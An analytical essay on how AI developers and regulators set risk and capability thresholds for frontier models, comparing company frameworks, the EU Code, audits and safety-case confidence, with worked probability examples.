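In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright requests. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety, and receiving a request does not establish that a company committed a violation.

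The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials could use such tests to check a company's claims about what its model can do, but not to estimate how many people want to misuse it.

### The case for limits on risk

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why regulators might want limits on risk itself. One is that the risks of cyber and biological attacks can be expressed in the same unit, which lets a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. They concede that risk estimates would allow this even without a limit.

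Another advantage of a limit is that a company sets it before estimating a model's risk. Suppose a company has spent $500 million training a model and then estimates that releasing it would add a 0.05% risk of a biological attack. It has a strong incentive to conclude that 0.05% is acceptable. If it had already committed to a limit of 0.01%, it would have to reduce the risk or openly break its own rule. A limit also lets the company choose its safeguards, so the rule does not become outdated when someone invents a better safeguard.

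But this moves the pressure from the limit to the estimate, and the same company may now find reasons to report 0.009%. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor. One might estimate the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen and another the chance that he can grow enough of it, so neither would know which estimate would keep the total below the limit. But whoever combines the estimates would still see the total and could choose which steps to include.

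Regulators could check the estimates themselves, but they would need expertise and a separate analysis for each case. The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and the new staff will have many other rules to enforce.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries. Maritime regulators instead calculated how much economic benefit an activity must bring to justify the risk of one death. They took this ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation and measured benefit by airlines' revenue. The same method could seriously undervalue AI if much of its benefit comes from scientific discoveries that companies can't charge for.

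Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company first sets a limit on risk. It then models how people could use AI to cause harm, and works out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the limit. That level becomes its capability threshold, and the company bases its release decision mainly on this threshold. It can also apply the risk limit directly, but with less weight. For example, if it estimates that a model's risk is above the limit, it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

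The compromise still relies on the uncertain risk estimate but uses it earlier, when less money depends on the answer. An independent expert can also examine the reasoning before a launch is near. But a mistake in the estimate would affect every later model that the company compares with the threshold.

### What three companies measure

When they wrote in 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a model's abilities *could* cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely this was. The likelihood is still missing from most thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's CB-1 threshold with the corresponding ones in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

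| Threshold | What the model can do | Includes likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | No |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | No |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale | Yes, but without a number |

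OpenAI compares its models with a 2021 baseline, so the baseline doesn't rise each time a rival releases a model. If every company compared its new model with the best existing one, each could conclude that it was adding almost nothing, even if their models together added a lot. But the comparison with 2021 doesn't measure how much help a release adds today, so it can't be used directly in a break-even calculation.

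Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, so an assessor applying it literally would need to estimate how many people will try to cause that harm. Two assessors who agree about what a model can do could then disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, and the wording includes no figure that would settle the disagreement.

A company can't judge the likelihood of an attack it has never considered. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

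### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, this level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

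This classification depends on what Astra can do, because the definition does not mention how many people might use it for an attack. An estimate that attacks were unlikely could not have changed the classification, but it could have affected what OpenAI did next, such as how many testers it gave access to.

The August statement would have been clearer if it had given a different probability, the chance that Astra really had the ability. Suppose strict controls cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion in expected harm if the model is at the Critical level. The controls are worthwhile if the chance that the model is at that level exceeds 2%. "Cannot rule out" could mean 3% or 60%, and the company should adopt the controls in either case. But if the only effective measure were a long delay costing $3 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded 30%, and the company would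 need to know whether the chance was closer to 3% or 60%.

In September 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, which concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Both findings are again based on evidence about the model's ability, but a negative finding is harder to establish because testers may miss an ability if they don't use the model skilfully enough.

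Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that CB-1 abilities add a 0.01% yearly risk of an attack costing $500 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the testers missed CB-2 abilities, and that those would add a 0.1% yearly risk of an attack costing $20 trillion. The expected loss is then

5% × 0.1% × $20 trillion = $1 billion a year.

In this example, the threshold that the model officially hasn't reached accounts for 20 times as much expected harm as the one it has. A company that treats "not reached" as "no risk" would put nearly all its effort into the smaller risk. A probability could therefore have changed how the company responded to the finding that the threshold wasn't reached, even if it didn't change the finding.

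The chance that testers missed an ability is also easier to estimate than the number of would-be attackers, because a company can check how often later tests found abilities that earlier ones missed. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for such problems, and includes the past accuracy of similar assessments among the factors the margin should take into account.

### The probability behind a capability threshold

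Critics of capability thresholds argue that each one conceals a probability. The compromise proposed by Koessler and colleagues shows how that could happen. Suppose a company accepts an added risk of 0.01 percentage points a year that someone acquires a biological weapon. It assumes one serious attempt every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. It also assumes that half of all attackers would try to use its model and that its safeguards would stop 80% of them, so 10% of attackers would get help. The most that the model may add to an attacker's chance of success is then

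0.01% ÷ (0.02 × 10%) = 5 percentage points.

The company might publish this as a rule that it will add stronger protections once a model raises a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The company used a probability of attack to calculate that threshold, although the rule doesn't include it. The table shows how much yearly risk a model exactly at the threshold would add if one of the assumptions changed and the company kept the same rule.

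| Situation | Attempts a year | Attackers who get help | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.02 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Attempts triple | 0.06 | 10% | 0.03 |
| A jailbreak spreads, and safeguards stop only 20% | 0.02 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Thieves publish the model, and every attacker uses it | 0.02 | 100% | 0.10 |

In the last case the risk is ten times what the company meant to accept, even though the model's ability is the same and it has passed every test. A threshold can also be too strict. If sellers of synthetic DNA began to screen all their orders, an attacker would be less likely to succeed, and the threshold might be stricter than necessary. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that ignore likelihood may set thresholds too low.

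But an outsider can't infer a single probability from the threshold. A limit of 5 points also fits a company that accepts ten times the risk (0.1 percentage points) and expects ten times as many attempts. It also fits a company that chose 5 points because its laboratory trial couldn't detect anything smaller. As the critics say, a threshold keeps risk low only under certain assumptions about attackers, access and safeguards. But the company may not have made those assumptions, and nobody can recover them from the published rule.

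The practical remedy is to publish the assumptions with the threshold. The EU Code comes close to requiring this, since a signatory's report to the AI Office must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. A company could state that it will review the 5-point rule if safeguards stop fewer than half of simulated attackers. Testers can monitor that condition continuously, whereas a tripling of serious attempts is much harder to notice.

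### Which is easier to audit

Supporters of capability thresholds often reply that an auditor can check them. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding, similarly accepts only evidence that someone can verify through observation, measurement or testing. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, report that the programme doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

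A capability threshold has this advantage only if it describes something people can measure. The company thresholds use "significantly help" and "meaningful" without specifying how much help is enough. Even the hypothetical 5-point rule would be hard to check in a trial of novices doing laboratory work. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an auditor needs about 435 people in each group. The trial with mid-2025 models had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. A computer-based hacking test costs far less to repeat than a laboratory trial, so cyber thresholds are easier to audit than biological ones.

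A test that is easy to run may still be a poor guide to risk because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, capability scores often leave out how attackers behave and how ability leads to harm. An auditor might confirm that a model scored 40% on a set of hacking puzzles, even though neither she nor the company knows whether that score is dangerous. If a risk model is published, she can't verify its estimate of how often people will attempt an attack, but she can replace it with her own and see whether the decision changes.

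In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working for SaferAI, rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, whether numerical or qualitative.

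These scores partly reflect the choice of standard. SaferAI's criteria come from a framework that some of the same researchers developed, and that framework treats an explicit risk tolerance as essential. A company that considers numerical probabilities of misuse meaningless would score badly on that item however carefully it tests its models. The ratings also cover written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. But the finding about undefined words matters to both sides of the dispute, because an auditor can't check a likelihood threshold or a capability threshold that depends on such words.

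Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then struggle to examine it. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any single company appearing to lower its own.

California's law may discourage precise commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one company promises to keep the added risk below 0.01% and another promises to keep it "acceptable". If both release a model with an estimated risk of 0.02%, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A regulator could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every large developer to state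 a measurable limit on risk or capability.

### Confidence in a safety case

Companies can also argue for a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An auditor can challenge each claim separately but still has to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to express that confidence as a number, using a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

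Barrett and colleagues worked through the part of the template that deals with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The main claim in this part is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five more, and the company to switch the model off within another day. They assigned these claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. Including four supporting claims about the evidence and reasoning lowers the result to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each claim, gives zero.

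To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more claims, so the company would need even more confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

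The low results come partly from the method. Multiplying the probabilities treats the claims as independent, but a well-funded team that detects attacks quickly is probably also quick to respond to them. Adding another uncertain claim always lowers the result, even if the longer argument is more careful. Barrett and colleagues also assume that every claim is necessary. If the company had two monitoring systems, each with a 60% chance of detecting an attack in time, and they failed independently, at least one would detect it 84% of the time.

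They tried to make the inputs more reproducible by using 50 simulated experts, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini assigned different roles. The panel assigned a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Results varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs, but every run could repeat the same mistake. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the public forecasts on Metaculus. That is some evidence that it can forecast ordinary events, but it doesn't show that the panel can predict what a company's executives would do during a cyberattack.

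Confidence in the argument is also different from the probability of misuse, because an attack need not follow if the argument is wrong. The two have to be combined. Suppose a company is 95% confident in an argument that release adds a risk of 0.01%, and thinks the risk would be 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is

(95% × 0.01%) + (5% × 1%) ≈ 0.06%,

or six times what the argument claims. Almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. A company that reports only the 0.01% would leave out the larger part of its own estimate.

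### Fixed requirements and estimates together

Touzet and colleagues compared five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them use both fixed tests and probabilities. Aircraft designers must show that an airliner can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks estimate the probability of large losses, and regulators also make them show that they would survive a specified recession. Even submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology, for example to estimate the risk of fire from lithium-ion batteries.

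Nuclear engineers have good reason to use both a fixed list of accidents and probabilistic models. A reactor must withstand every serious accident on the list, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if a safety system fails at the same time. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island combined several equipment failures and human errors, and analysts working from a fixed list had struggled to foresee such combinations. Probabilistic models are better at finding them because they examine thousands of possible sequences. Separate thresholds for cyber and biological capabilities could similarly miss an attacker who uses a model's hacking skills to steal data on a dangerous pathogen.

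Touzet and colleagues outline one possible system for AI in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, so they would add fixed guarantees against them. They admit that nobody can currently provide such guarantees for AI, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can inspect part by part. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

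The fixed requirements in those industries do not reduce risk to zero. An airliner that meets the requirement to climb after one engine fails can still lose both engines. It would also be difficult to prove that a model cannot be misused, since the same harmless-looking answer about growing cells may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

A more realistic fixed requirement would describe an attacker and a test, much as the design basis threat does for nuclear plants. For instance, a company might have to show that a team of ten specialists can't get useful help with a biological weapon from its model in 200 hours. An auditor could repeat that test without knowing how many such teams exist.

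An estimate of likelihood would then help decide whether ten specialists is the right standard. Suppose serious attempts happen once every 50 years on average. If 90% of them come from groups weaker than the test team, stronger groups make one attempt every 500 years. If only half do, stronger groups make one every 100 years, and a regulator has much more reason to demand a harder test.
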